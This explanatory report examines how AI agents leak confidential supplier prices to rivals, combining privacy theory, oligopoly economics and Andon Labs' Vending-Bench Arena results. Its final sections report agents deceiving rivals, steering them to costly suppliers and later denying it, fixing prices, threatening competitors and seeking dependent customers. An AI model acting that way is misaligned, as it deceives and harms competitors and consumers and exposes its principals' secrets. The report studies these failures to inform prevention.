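# Information leakage between cooperating AI agents: how supplier prices reach competitors, and how to prevent it

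## Agents, their owners and the information they hold

Information leakage between AI agents happens when one company's agent passes confidential information to a recipient that the company did not authorise to have it. The recipient is often another company's agent, and a friendly question can be enough to cause a leak without any hacking. Leakage has become a practical concern because companies have begun to use agents for work such as buying and negotiating, in which the same program reads the company's commercial secrets and writes to outsiders. The prices a company pays its suppliers are among the secrets most worth protecting, because a competitor who learns them can use them immediately.

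Trade with agents on both sides is still new. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, marketplaces and financial firms and found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents with one another. Walmart already uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers within preset limits, but people still answer on the supplier's side. That can change without notice, because a system built for human suppliers or customers becomes a multi-agent system as soon as one of them starts using an agent (Reid et al., 2026).

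### What a business agent holds

In this report, an agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as email, databases and payments. The model itself only turns text into more text. Software around it converts some of that text into actions, runs them and feeds the results back as new text, so the system plans, acts, observes what happened and repeats. A purchasing agent asked to reorder hinges might check the stock, open last year's contract, write to two suppliers, read their replies and draft an order. The person or company an agent acts for is its principal.

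The model's context window holds everything it can read at a given step, including the instructions, the correspondence so far and whatever the tools returned. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes or files that the software saves and retrieves later. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a memory module often just manages what goes into the context window. So when the agent answers a supplier's email, the context window may contain the supplier's question alongside a rival supplier's quote and the finance department's spending limit.

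*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test of office agents co-written by several people at Microsoft, lists what such an agent can come across, including contracts, budgets, purchase orders, vendor quotes, margin analyses, board minutes and unfinished negotiation drafts. Several of these contain supplier pricing, which covers the price itself, the discounts, the payment terms and the supplier's identity. The identity is included because a price is far more useful to someone who knows which supplier to ask for it.

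An agent can reveal a price without stating it. If it mentions an order of 10,000 hinges in one message and the €42,000 invoice for them in another, anyone who sees both messages can calculate that the supplier charges €4.20 a hinge.

### How information gets from one agent to another

A channel is any path by which one agent's output can reach another agent. Examples from Reid and colleagues include a structured call from one program to another, a message in ordinary language, and a set of files that several agents read and write. A structured call has fixed fields, such as part number, quantity and delivery date, so it can carry a price only if someone has created a field that can hold one. A message in ordinary language has no such limit, so an agent explaining why it needs delivery by March can include anything from its context window.

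Shared files are easy to overlook because agents write to them without addressing anyone. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies work side by side, a model called o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, looking for the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it. A real supplier price would spread through a shared file in the same way. Messages between agents and entries in their shared memory are internal channels when they don't appear in the final output, so a manager who reads only the finished order will never see them.

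### One message, three settings

Whether a message does harm depends mostly on whose interests the receiving agent serves. Suppose a furniture maker buys hinges from a supplier called Brandt, and its purchasing agent writes, "We pay Brandt €4.20 a hinge, with 60 days to pay, and €3.90 above 50,000 units."

If the recipient is the furniture maker's own finance agent, both agents have the same principal. The finance agent needs the figures to forecast cash, and a competent purchasing department would send the same message. Sharing within the company still has limits, since the agent that answers customers on the company's website has no use for the figures.

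The case is less clear when the principals share some interests and not others. The furniture maker and Brandt both want the sale to go through, but each wants the larger part of the gain. Brandt learns nothing from the message because it set the price itself, but it would learn a great deal from the buyer's spending limit. If a second hinge supplier receives the same message, it may bid below €4.20. But if it was about to offer €3.80, it may realize that €4.10 will do. A good buyer sometimes takes that risk, but the decision belongs to the buyer. Partners with mixed interests can also share some information and withhold the rest. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks worked on fraud detection by sharing patterns while keeping their customer data to themselves.

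In the final case, the recipient is a competing furniture maker's agent, which has politely asked whether anyone knows a decent source of hinges. The same message now does harm because the competitor learns a rival's costs, a supplier's name and a price to demand from that supplier. Agents in the Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses, sent messages of this kind. A cooperative disposition, the tendency to answer requests, share what one has and assume that others mean well, makes an agent prone to this. When agents all work for the same principal, that tendency is most of what makes them useful.

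Reid and colleagues classify deployments differently, by how much common governance binds the agents: one organisation controls them all, several organisations follow agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no authority at all. The two classifications do not always match. Two sellers on one marketplace may follow the same rules and still be competitors, and a hinge supplier that also makes cabinets is both partner and rival to the same customer. Governance determines who can stop a leak, but the harm it does depends on the recipient's interests.

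### What counts as leakage

Leakage occurs when information reaches a recipient that the principal did not authorise to have it, with or without an attacker. This definition is somewhat wider than what Reid and colleagues call context leakage, in which data that a system handles for one principal appears in the context of another. It also covers a price that passes without authorisation from a company's purchasing agent to the same company's customer-service agent.

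Copying the contract database with a stolen password is theft rather than leakage, because no agent passed the data on. If the same intruder emails the purchasing agent hidden instructions to forward the contract, and the agent does so, that is leakage with an attacker. Leakage without an attacker is less familiar. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) observes that older privacy work on multi-agent systems assumed agents that faithfully execute their programming, whereas agents built on language models may "overshare" without any adversarial prompting. Defences that look only for attacks will therefore miss leaks that occur when an agent answers an ordinary question.

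Deliberate disclosure in a negotiation is not leakage either. A buyer who shows Brandt's quote to a second supplier in the hope of a better one has decided to reveal it. A false claim ("we have an offer at €3.50") may be bad faith, but it reveals no secret. However, principals seldom spell out what they authorise. Two experienced purchasing managers might disagree about whether "get the best price you can" permits the agent to quote Brandt's terms to others. Reid and colleagues describe a general gap between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it at the time, and many doubtful cases of leakage result from that gap.

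When pricing agents collude to keep prices above the competitive level, their owners usually gain and customers lose, whereas a leak harms the principal whose agent sent the message. Agents can also collude without exchanging messages. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software (an older kind, without a language model), margins rose where two or three stations competed, although the programs had no explicit means of communicating. A single conversation can still involve both leakage and collusion, because rivals who know each other's costs find it easier to keep prices high. Competition law can apply to such exchanges even if nobody intended them.

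### Contextual integrity

This suggests that no list of secret facts could settle which messages are proper, since the same hinge price was fine in one inbox and harmful in another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy on this observation. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) holds that the gathering and spreading of information must suit the context and follow its norms for distribution. For example, it is proper to send a patient's diagnosis to a doctor but not to an advertiser. Nissenbaum judges a flow of information only by whether it was appropriate, and does not equate privacy with secrecy or count data leakage as a harm in itself.

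To answer it one has to fill in five parameters, which Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives as follows:

- the sender, in a particular role;
- the recipient, also in a role;
- the subject, meaning whom the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves (in confidence, with consent, for sale, because the law requires it).

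The description is ambiguous if any of them is missing. "The purchasing agent disclosed a supplier's price" could describe either a routine report to an auditor who has promised confidentiality or a mistake.

Leakage is defined by what one principal has authorised, but contextual integrity, through its subject parameter, takes in everyone the information concerns. The hinge price is a fact about Brandt as well as the furniture maker, and Brandt may have granted the discount in confidence so that its other customers would not ask for the same. If the furniture maker tells its agent to share the price, nothing has leaked, because the principal authorised it, but the flow still breaks the norm under which Brandt gave the price.

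Nissenbaum also reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has pressed for adding a sixth parameter to the five, how the recipient uses the information, and she says that she is increasingly persuaded. Supplier prices support his view. A customs broker needs the value of a shipment for the declaration, but could also use that figure to advise another importer on what to pay.

Nissenbaum wrote the theory for personal information, so applying it to companies needs some care. The case for keeping a hinge price confidential has little to do with dignity or autonomy. But she judges norms partly by the purposes of the context they belong to, and one purpose of commerce is competition between firms. Fu and colleagues extend the theory to business documents, classifying them by whether the recipient of a particular task ought to see them.

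Turning the theory into software is harder. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that existing attempts tend to treat the norms as fixed, drawing them from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or the designers' judgment, and that many only remove sensitive items from prompts. In clear cases people agree fairly well. Human annotators agreed with the labels that Fu and colleagues gave their documents between 82.5% and 95% of the time. That is encouraging for a benchmark, but less so for a filter that must decide on its own about messier material.

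### Why agents cannot simply keep quiet

An agent cannot buy parts without revealing some information. To get a quote, it must state the part, the quantity and the delivery date, and the supplier learns something about the plans of the agent's principal from each of these.

Fu and colleagues measured this trade-off in 125 simulated office tasks. In the standard version, the agent could retrieve four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not have. A second model checked which facts appeared in the agent's final message. DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, about 6% of the sensitive facts, but it conveyed only 53% of the essential ones. Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information lowered its leakage from 11.2% to 9.0%, but also cut the share of essential facts it conveyed from 93% to 81%.

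Tests show that an agent can often tell the facts a recipient needs from those the recipient should not see. When GPT-4.1 wrote to recipients outside the company, it conveyed over 99% of what they needed and leaked 2.4% of what they should not have seen. Across models, the correlation between conveying more and leaking more was only about 0.4, so an agent could convey more while leaking less. The tests used older models and synthetic documents, so the exact figures will not carry over to current systems. Even so, GPT-4.1 leaked at least one sensitive fact in about one in twelve external tasks, and a single leak is enough to reveal a supplier's price to a competitor.

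## What a competitor gains from a leaked supplier price

The harm a leaked price does depends on how the competitor can use it. A rival that reads the furniture maker's message about Brandt's €4.20 hinges learns the furniture maker's cost, the supplier's name and the agreed terms. Each helps the rival in a different way, but under some conditions the furniture maker is better off if its costs are known to the rival.

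### Cost, supplier and terms

A rival that learns only the sender's cost can predict the sender's prices, though its own costs stay the same. Suppose both firms are bidding to furnish a hotel. If the rival can work out that a wardrobe costs the sender €310 to build, it knows roughly how low the sender will bid, and it can bid just below that or not bid at all.

A rival that learns the supplier's name can ask Brandt for a quote, which could lower the rival's costs. This is worth doing even if the rival doesn't know the sender's price, as long as Brandt may be cheaper than its current supplier. The rival may not get the €4.20 price, because Brandt may have no spare capacity or may have promised the sender exclusivity.

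A rival that learns these terms knows what to ask for. If Brandt has already accepted €4.20 with 60 days to pay, the rival has little reason to settle for €4.60 with 30. It also knows that an order of 50,000 units would bring the price down to €3.90. The rival can use these figures to put pressure on its existing hinge supplier without contacting Brandt.

Brandt may match the price to win a new customer, or it may refuse because the sender's discount reflects a large and steady order. It may also decide that the discount is too expensive if it doesn't stay secret, and withdraw it when the sender's contract comes up for renewal. The sender can therefore lose money even if the rival never buys hinges from Brandt.

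### A worked example

A hypothetical market shows how much can be at stake. Two firms sell the same good at a price of 10 minus the total quantity they sell. The first firm has found a cheaper supplier and pays 1 per unit, while the second pays 4. Each firm chooses its quantity without seeing the other's choice, which economists call Cournot competition. The market is in equilibrium when neither firm could earn more by changing only its own quantity.

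A firm with unit cost *c* that sells *q* units while its rival sells *r* earns (10 − r − q − c) × q. Its profit is largest when q = (10 − c − r)/2. With unit costs of 1 and 4, the first firm's best quantity is (9 − r)/2 and the second's is (6 − r)/2. Both firms are at their best quantity only when the first sells 4 units and the second sells 1, where (9 − 1)/2 = 4 and (6 − 4)/2 = 1. The price is then 10 − 5 = 5, so the first firm makes 4 on each unit and earns 16, and the second makes 1 on its single unit.

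Suppose the first firm's agent reveals the supplier and the price, and the second firm also buys at 1. Each firm's best quantity is now (9 − r)/2, so each sells 3 units. The price falls to 4, and each firm makes a profit of 9. The first firm's profit has fallen by 7 and the second's has risen by 8, while buyers get 6 units at 4 each instead of 5 units at 5 each.

Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, rises from 12.5 to 18. (With this demand, it equals half the square of the quantity.) A competition economist might therefore welcome the leak, though the first firm would not, because it did the work of finding the supplier.

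These figures depend heavily on how the supplier reacts. If the supplier offers the second firm 2.5, the first firm sells 3.5 units and the second sells 2, at a price of 4.5. The first firm then earns 12.25 and the second earns 4. If the supplier instead ends the discount and charges both firms 2.5, each sells 2.5 units at a price of 5 and earns 6.25. The first firm then earns 9.75 less than before the leak, a bigger loss than if its rival had received the full discount. Buyers gain nothing, because the price in this market depends only on the sum of the two firms' costs, which is still 5.

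### When the rival learns the cost but cannot match it

In that example both firms knew each other's costs from the start, so the leak changed only what the second firm paid. To isolate the effect of knowing a rival's cost, suppose the second firm always pays 4. It considers the first firm equally likely to pay 1 or 7, so its best quantity is 2 units. The first firm sells 3.5 units and earns 12.25 if its cost is 1, or sells 0.5 units and earns 0.25 if its cost is 7.

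If the second firm learns that the first firm's cost is 1, it expects the first firm to sell a lot and cuts its own quantity to 1. The first firm then expands to 4 units and earns 16, which is 3.75 more than it would earn without the leak. Revealing a cost of 7 would reduce the first firm's profit by only 0.25, even though the second firm would expand to 3 units and drive it out of the market.

Firms that compete on price (Bertrand competition) have the opposite incentive. In an example with the same costs, each firm now posts a price. At equal prices each sells 3 units, and a firm takes one unit of sales from its rival for every 1 it charges below the rival's price. While the first firm's cost is secret, the second firm charges 7. If the first firm's cost is 1, it charges 5.5 and earns 20.25. If the second firm learns of this low cost, it expects a low price and cuts its own to 6. The first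 firm then lowers its price to 5 and earns 16.

| First firm's profit | Cost secret | Cost known to rival |
|---|---|---|
| Competing on quantity, cost 1 | 12.25 | 16 |
| Competing on quantity, cost 7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Average* | *6.25* | *8* |
| Competing on price, cost 1 | 20.25 | 16 |
| Competing on price, cost 7 | 2.25 | 4 |
| *Average* | *11.25* | *10* |

A firm sells the most when its costs are low, so that is when it benefits most from weaker competition. A rival that learns of the low costs produces less if the firms compete on quantity, but cuts its price if they compete on price.

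Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, established this contrast for two firms with private costs. When the firms compete on quantity (Cournot competition), each does best to share its cost information, whatever the other does. When they compete on price (Bertrand competition), each does best to conceal it. These incentives reverse when the uncertainty is about demand that both firms face. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, similarly found that firms competing on quantity reveal everything about parameters specific to each firm and nothing about a parameter common to all of them.

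Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, studied Cournot competition with linear demand and found that exchanging cost data raises expected profits and total welfare but lowers expected consumer surplus. The same happens in the quantity example, where total sales are either 5.5 or 2.5 units when the first firm's cost is secret, and either 5 or 3 when its rival knows it. The average is 4 in both cases. But consumer surplus grows with the square of the quantity, so buyers gain more when sales are above average than they lose when sales are equally far below it. Sharing the cost makes these swings smaller, which lowers average consumer surplus from 9.125 to 8.5. Total welfare still rises, because more of the output comes from whichever firm has the lower cost.

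### How far the theory applies to leaks

These results describe firms that decide whether to share their costs or keep them secret before they know what those costs are, so the averages in the table matter most. An agent leaks a cost that its principal already has, so the individual rows are more relevant. A firm with an unusually good discount is in the "cost 1" rows, where the gap between the two kinds of competition is wider than in the averages.

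Firms that know their costs may end up revealing them. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, describe how this happens when firms can prove their costs. Each firm wants its rivals to think its costs are low, so firms with low costs reveal them. Rivals then infer that a silent firm has higher costs, and this continues until the whole market is informed. The process can fail if rivals think a firm might not know its own cost, because they can then infer little from its silence.

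The theory also usually assumes that a firm can hide its cost but can't lie about it. An agent that merely says it pays €4.20 could be lying, though an attached invoice might rule that out. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) studies two firms whose claims nobody can verify. It identifies conditions under which such claims convey nothing, and shows that communication through a third party can still be informative. A rival may find an accidental leak more believable than a deliberate announcement, because it has less reason to suspect a bluff.

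Competitors' costs can also move together. If Brandt's price has risen because steel has become more expensive, a rival that sees the sender's new price learns something about what it will soon pay. Currarini and Feri study the extreme case, in which the firms' costs are perfectly correlated and each firm has only imperfect information about them. Concealing information is then the dominant strategy for firms that compete on quantity, the opposite of Gal-Or's result for private costs.

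Currarini and Feri also state a general rule that a firm always benefits when rivals learn more about its profits. This seems to contradict Gal-Or, but the rule doesn't cover price competition with private costs. The profit formula behind it has no term in which a firm's cost is multiplied by its rival's price. Under price competition that term matters, because the rival's price affects how many units the firm sells, and the firm pays its cost on each of them.

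For supplier pricing, the most important assumption in Gal-Or's and Shapiro's models is that a rival that learns of a firm's low cost can adjust its own quantity or price but not lower its own cost. This is reasonable if the low cost comes from an efficient factory or a well-trained workforce. It's much less reasonable if it comes from a supplier's price, which the rival may be able to get by calling the supplier. The argument that firms benefit from revealing their costs therefore applies only to leaks that don't help the rival buy more cheaply, for instance because the message leaves out the supplier's name or because the supplier has nothing more to sell.

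### Leaks through a shared supplier

Information can also reach a rival through a company that trades with both firms. *Information Leakage in Supply Chains*, by Kong, Rajagopalan and Zhang, reviews models of this and distinguishes direct leakage, in which a supplier passes on what a customer told it, from indirect leakage, in which a third party infers the information from what the supplier does. For example, a supplier that raises its wholesale price after seeing one retailer's sales forecast signals to the other retailers that demand is strong. A confidentiality agreement can prevent direct leakage but often fails to prevent indirect leakage.

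Newbury Comics, a small American music chain, was good at spotting hits early. It shared its sales data with SoundScan, a firm that tracked record sales. SoundScan passed the data to record labels and to Handleman, a company that managed the shelves of large retailers such as Walmart. Newbury stopped sharing when it realised that its data were helping Walmart decide what to stock.

Li's *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (2002) models a manufacturer that sells to several retailers, who compete on quantity. If a retailer shares information with the manufacturer, the manufacturer can use it to set a wholesale price that takes more of the retailer's profit, which always discourages sharing. Rival retailers may also learn the information and adjust their orders. This leakage effect discourages retailers from sharing demand information but encourages them to share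 their costs, because a rival orders less when it learns that a retailer's cost is low.

When retailers share their costs, the leakage effect can outweigh the manufacturer's gain. In Kong and colleagues' account of the model, every retailer prefers to disclose its costs if the correlation between retailers' costs is below 2(n² − n − 1)/(2n² − n − 1), where *n* is the number of retailers. The threshold is 0.4 with two retailers and about 0.94 with ten. Above it, the retailers may all share or none may. These costs are the retailers' own, separate from the wholesale price. The furniture maker's equivalent would be telling a timber merchant what it pays Brandt for hinges. The result again assumes that rivals who learn the hinge price can't buy at that price.

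In the model in Anand and Goyal's *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain* (2009), an established retailer and a new competitor buy from the same supplier, and only the established retailer knows whether demand is high or low. It orders first, and the supplier decides whether to show that order to the newcomer. Suppose the consumer price exceeds the wholesale price by 16 minus the total quantity when demand is high, and by 4 minus the total quantity when demand is low. The established retailer orders 8 units when demand is high and 2 when it is low. The newcomer sees the order, infers the state of demand, and orders 4 units when it is high and 1 when it is low.

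In this model, the supplier always leaks the established retailer's order to the newcomer. Its wholesale price is already fixed, so it wants to sell as many units as possible, and showing the newcomer a large order persuades it to order more. Staying silent only when demand is low would not help, because the newcomer would infer low demand from the silence. When high and low demand are closer together, the established retailer may distort its orders to influence what the newcomer believes about demand. This can cost the retailer so much that it would rather not know whether demand is high or low, even if the information were free.

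A later *Comment on "Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain"* found errors in the analysis of the case where the retailer places the same order whatever the demand. That outcome fails the test Anand and Goyal used to rule out equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs. Under two alternative tests, the overall results are qualitatively the same.

The choice of contract can remove the supplier's reason to leak. Kong and colleagues show that a supplier which receives a share of retail revenue may prefer to keep an order secret, because it no longer gains from every extra unit it sells. *Supply Chain Contracts That Prevent Information Leakage* (Chen and Özer, 2019) analyses retailers that must stock up before they know how much they will sell. In its model, neither a wholesale price alone nor one combined with a fixed fee can prevent leakage. Contracts that move some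 of the risk of unsold or insufficient stock between supplier and retailer may prevent it. One example is a buy-back contract, in which the supplier takes back unsold goods.

These models mostly concern demand and order quantities, and a supplier probably has different incentives when it comes to its own discounts. Brandt might profit from telling one customer that another has placed a large order, but it would rarely want to reveal that the other customer pays less. A negotiated price is therefore more likely to leak from the buyer's side, where an agent can reveal it while trying to be helpful.

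### Who loses, and whether consumers gain

A leaked supplier price will often both show a rival what the first firm pays and help the rival buy more cheaply. If the firms compete on quantity, these two effects move the first firm's profit in opposite directions. In the example, the first firm earns 12.25 while its cost of 1 is secret, 16 if its rival learns the cost but cannot match it, and 9 if the rival also buys at 1, so the whole leak costs it 3.25. If the firms compete on price, both effects lower its profit, from 20.25 to 16 and then to 9. Competing vending machines, like those in the Vending-Bench Arena, are closer to price competition because they post prices and sell to whoever comes. The quantity model suits firms that must commit to output or capacity in advance.

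A leak can be harmless when the rival can't get the same price or already pays less. The sender can gain if its costs are low, the firms compete on quantity and the rival still can't buy more cheaply. But an agent answering an email is unlikely to know all of this. Whether the rival could get the same deal depends on Brandt's capacity, its other contracts and its willingness to negotiate, and the agent may not have any of this information in its context window.

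Consumers do best when the rival obtains the lower cost. In the quantity example, they pay 4.5 while the low cost is secret, and the price falls to 4 once both firms buy at 1. If the rival learns the low cost but can't match it, the price rises to 5, and part of the sender's gain comes from its customers paying more. Under price competition, the rival cuts its price once it learns of the low cost, so consumers gain even if the rival can't buy any more cheaply.

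The gain to consumers may not last. Suppliers that expect their discounts to leak may offer fewer of them, and a buyer has less reason to spend months finding a cheaper supplier if competitors will soon pay the same price.

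## The Vending-Bench Arena: agents that gave supplier prices to rivals

Neighbouring vending machines compete on price, so an owner can lose a lot if a competitor learns its supplier prices. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well AI models run businesses, simulated such a market. In February 2026, agents in the simulation gave supplier prices to agents on an opposing team. In other rounds, agents have hidden their suppliers, steered rivals towards expensive ones and quoted made-up supplier prices.

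### A year with one vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can from one vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email and moves the deliveries from a storage room to the machine. Its sales depend on its prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

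Andon Labs made good suppliers hard to find. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or don't deliver what they promised. Even honest ones charge as much as they can, and a reliable one may go out of business. The models with the best results negotiate persistently or keep looking until they find a cheaper supplier.

Agents pay suppliers very different prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that its successor, Opus 4.8, accepted. OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 once bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. An agent that negotiates poorly could save more from one email naming the right supplier than from weeks of haggling.

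A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), far more than fits in a context window. The software therefore condenses older material, and the agent keeps its own notes. Late in the run, an agent may no longer see the email in which it learned a supplier's price, or the one in which it passed the price on.

### Several machines at one location

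In the Arena version, each agent runs its own machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Andon Labs lets them collaborate but normally scores each agent only on its own balance. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew they were writing to other AIs but saw only human names, so they couldn't tell which model was which. They could also complain to a simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

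Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. In July, one agent's water sales fell to zero overnight after a rival undercut it by one cent. A cheap supplier is therefore worth much more to an agent if no rival uses it. Suppose one agent has found water at $1.20 a bottle and its only rival pays $1.50. The first agent can charge $1.49 and take every sale, earning 29 cents a bottle, because the rival would lose money by matching that price. If the first agent tells the rival where it buys, the rival can also lower its price to $1.20 without losing money, and a price war could eliminate the first agent's 29-cent profit.

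### Four agents looking for their teammates

Andon Labs changed the rules for the team round of February 2026. Two of the four agents ran on GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the other two on Claude models. Each agent had a teammate among the other three, but Andon Labs did not tell the agents who was who, so they had to work it out.

According to press coverage, agents paired up with competitors in more than half the runs. The Claude agents shared supplier pricing and strategy, and GLM-5 won both rounds of the contest. Without the agents' messages, it is hard to tell how detailed the prices were or whether anyone had asked for them.

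The agents paired with competitors in more than half of the runs, which is roughly what random choice would produce. Four agents can split into two pairs in three ways, and only one of the three puts every agent with its real teammate, so agents choosing at random would end up with competitors in two-thirds of the runs. The result is therefore not evidence that the agents preferred their rivals or that GLM-5 tricked anyone. It does suggest that the agents learned little about who was on their side from whatever they asked one another.

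Even that conclusion is shaky, because there were few runs. If there had been five, agents that guessed at random would have had about an 80% chance of pairing wrongly in most of them. But agents that were fairly good at this, and found the right partner two times out of three, would still have had about a 20% chance of doing so.

A wrong pairing hurts the sender because the rival learns about a cheap supplier while the real teammate keeps paying the old price. GLM-5's win is consistent with this, but GLM-5 may also have been better at running vending machines. Its successors GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both rank slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 on Andon Labs' single-player leaderboard. If the pairings were close to random, the difference in balances between runs in which Claude agents found each other and runs in which they didn't would estimate what a wrong pairing cost.

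### Helpfulness or mistaken identity

The obvious explanation for the leaks is a cooperative disposition, since developers train these models to answer questions and be useful.

However, some of the agents were mistaken about their own identity. A language model can get its own name only from its training and its instructions, and training text contains many conversations with other companies' models, which can lead it to give the wrong name. Suppose a GLM-5 agent mistakenly identifies itself as Claude. A Claude agent that is looking for another Claude then sends it their supplier's prices. Neither agent has lied, and the Claude agent meant to share the prices only with a teammate, as its instructions allowed, but they have still reached a rival.

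Andon Labs asked the agents to cooperate, and an agent can't cooperate with an unknown partner without revealing some information. If all four had kept quiet until they were certain, they might never have found their teammates. (How sure an agent should be before believing a claimed teammate is a question of trust calibration.) An agent that shares a price under these rules may be doing its job with poor information about who its teammates are.

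Mistaken identity, together with the request to cooperate, seems the better explanation because it accounts for prices going to rivals without assuming that Claude agents would tell anyone anything. In an ordinary Arena round that Andon Labs described in the same month, a Claude agent kept its good suppliers secret from its competitors. But both factors can contribute, since a helpful agent may also ask for little proof of identity.

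The February contest had no control condition that could separate the two explanations. The most useful control would keep the same four agents and the same request to cooperate, but tell each agent who its teammate is. The Claude agents would still send prices to GLM-5 if the cause was a general readiness to help, and would stop if they had shared prices only because they mistook it for a teammate.

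Andon Labs could test two further variations. It could tell each agent which model it runs on but not which models the other three run on. If wrong pairings then fell well below two-thirds, the agents' mistakes about their own models had caused much of the problem. It could also drop the teams and score each agent individually, keeping the same models and means of communication, to see how much agents share without being asked. Each variation would need many runs, because all the emails an agent sends in a run follow from the same early guess about who is a friend. A hundred emails from one run are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred from different runs.

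### An agent that hid its good suppliers

The Claude agent that kept its suppliers secret ran on Opus 4.6 and competed against the older Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which summarises a post that Andon Labs published on 5 February, reports that Opus 4.6 persuaded all three to coordinate retail prices with it, at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. At the same time, it concealed its own suppliers and directed its rivals to expensive ones.

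An agent can use supplier information against rivals in this way without revealing its own supplier, price or terms. A rival that takes the tip has higher costs, so it has to charge more or earn less. It may also stop searching for suppliers because it believes it has just been helped.

Opus 4.6 also profited directly from keeping its suppliers secret. When GPT-5.2's agent ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. A buyer accepts such prices only if it doesn't know a cheaper source or can't wait for a delivery. If Opus 4.6 had shared its supplier list earlier in the year, GPT-5.2 might still have run out, but it would have known what the goods were worth.

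Several simulated months later, Opus 4.6 denied ever sending competitors to expensive suppliers, Futurism reports. It may have been lying, or its earlier emails may no longer have been in its context window.

Andon Labs had told the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. The published prompt also gives the agent a name, an employer, a storage address and an explanation of how it will be judged, so Claude World exaggerates in presenting that line as the entire instruction. An agent trying to maximise its own balance has a clear reason to keep a cheap supplier secret, while the agents in the team round had a clear reason to share one.

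### Price agreements and supplier power

Andon Labs' reports over the following months were mostly about agreements on retail prices, which would be illegal between real competitors in many countries. These agreements also involve supplier prices, because agents that want to set a minimum price need some idea of one another's costs, and an agent that supplies its rivals can punish those that charge less.

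OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seems to have stayed out of such agreements. Blockchain News reported in April that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with cleaner tactics, but its source was a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, who has an interest in the comparison. Andon Labs' own results from May and June are better evidence.

In May, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices and divided up markets, though less often than earlier models. In one run, the agent noticed that it could report others for unfair behaviour and wondered whether someone might report it. It concluded that the rules didn't forbid coordination, accepted a price agreement, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened agents that broke such agreements, and warned one competitor that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast the competitor in a price war. Whether or not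 this was true, the agent volunteered a claim about its own and its ally's finances because it expected the claim to frighten the competitor.

Andon Labs found no other deception by Opus 4.8. The model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run, and it lost in the Arena to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It was gullible with suppliers but hard on competitors, which is evidence against treating cooperativeness as a single trait that makes an agent equally open with everyone.

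Claude Fable 5 did more to organise its rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 proposed price agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten, so the difference is only suggestive.

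Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Every email to a rival is another chance to leak information, even if the email isn't about prices. The volume doesn't fully explain the collusion, because Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's even after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails.

In one run, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." An agent that manages this knows what its rival pays, because it sets the price. The rival learns only the marked-up price and can't work out what the goods originally cost. The arrangement lasts until the rival finds the original supplier, so the supplier's name becomes the agent's most valuable secret. Andon Labs says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model,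 Mythos Preview, had also used their control over supplies to dictate competitors' prices. Fable 5 still finished behind both of its opponents.

The competitors in the July round were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement, under which nobody would sell drinks bought at $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14, which stopped Opus 5's water sales. When Opus 5 matched the new price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the management and demanded a penalty or disqualification.

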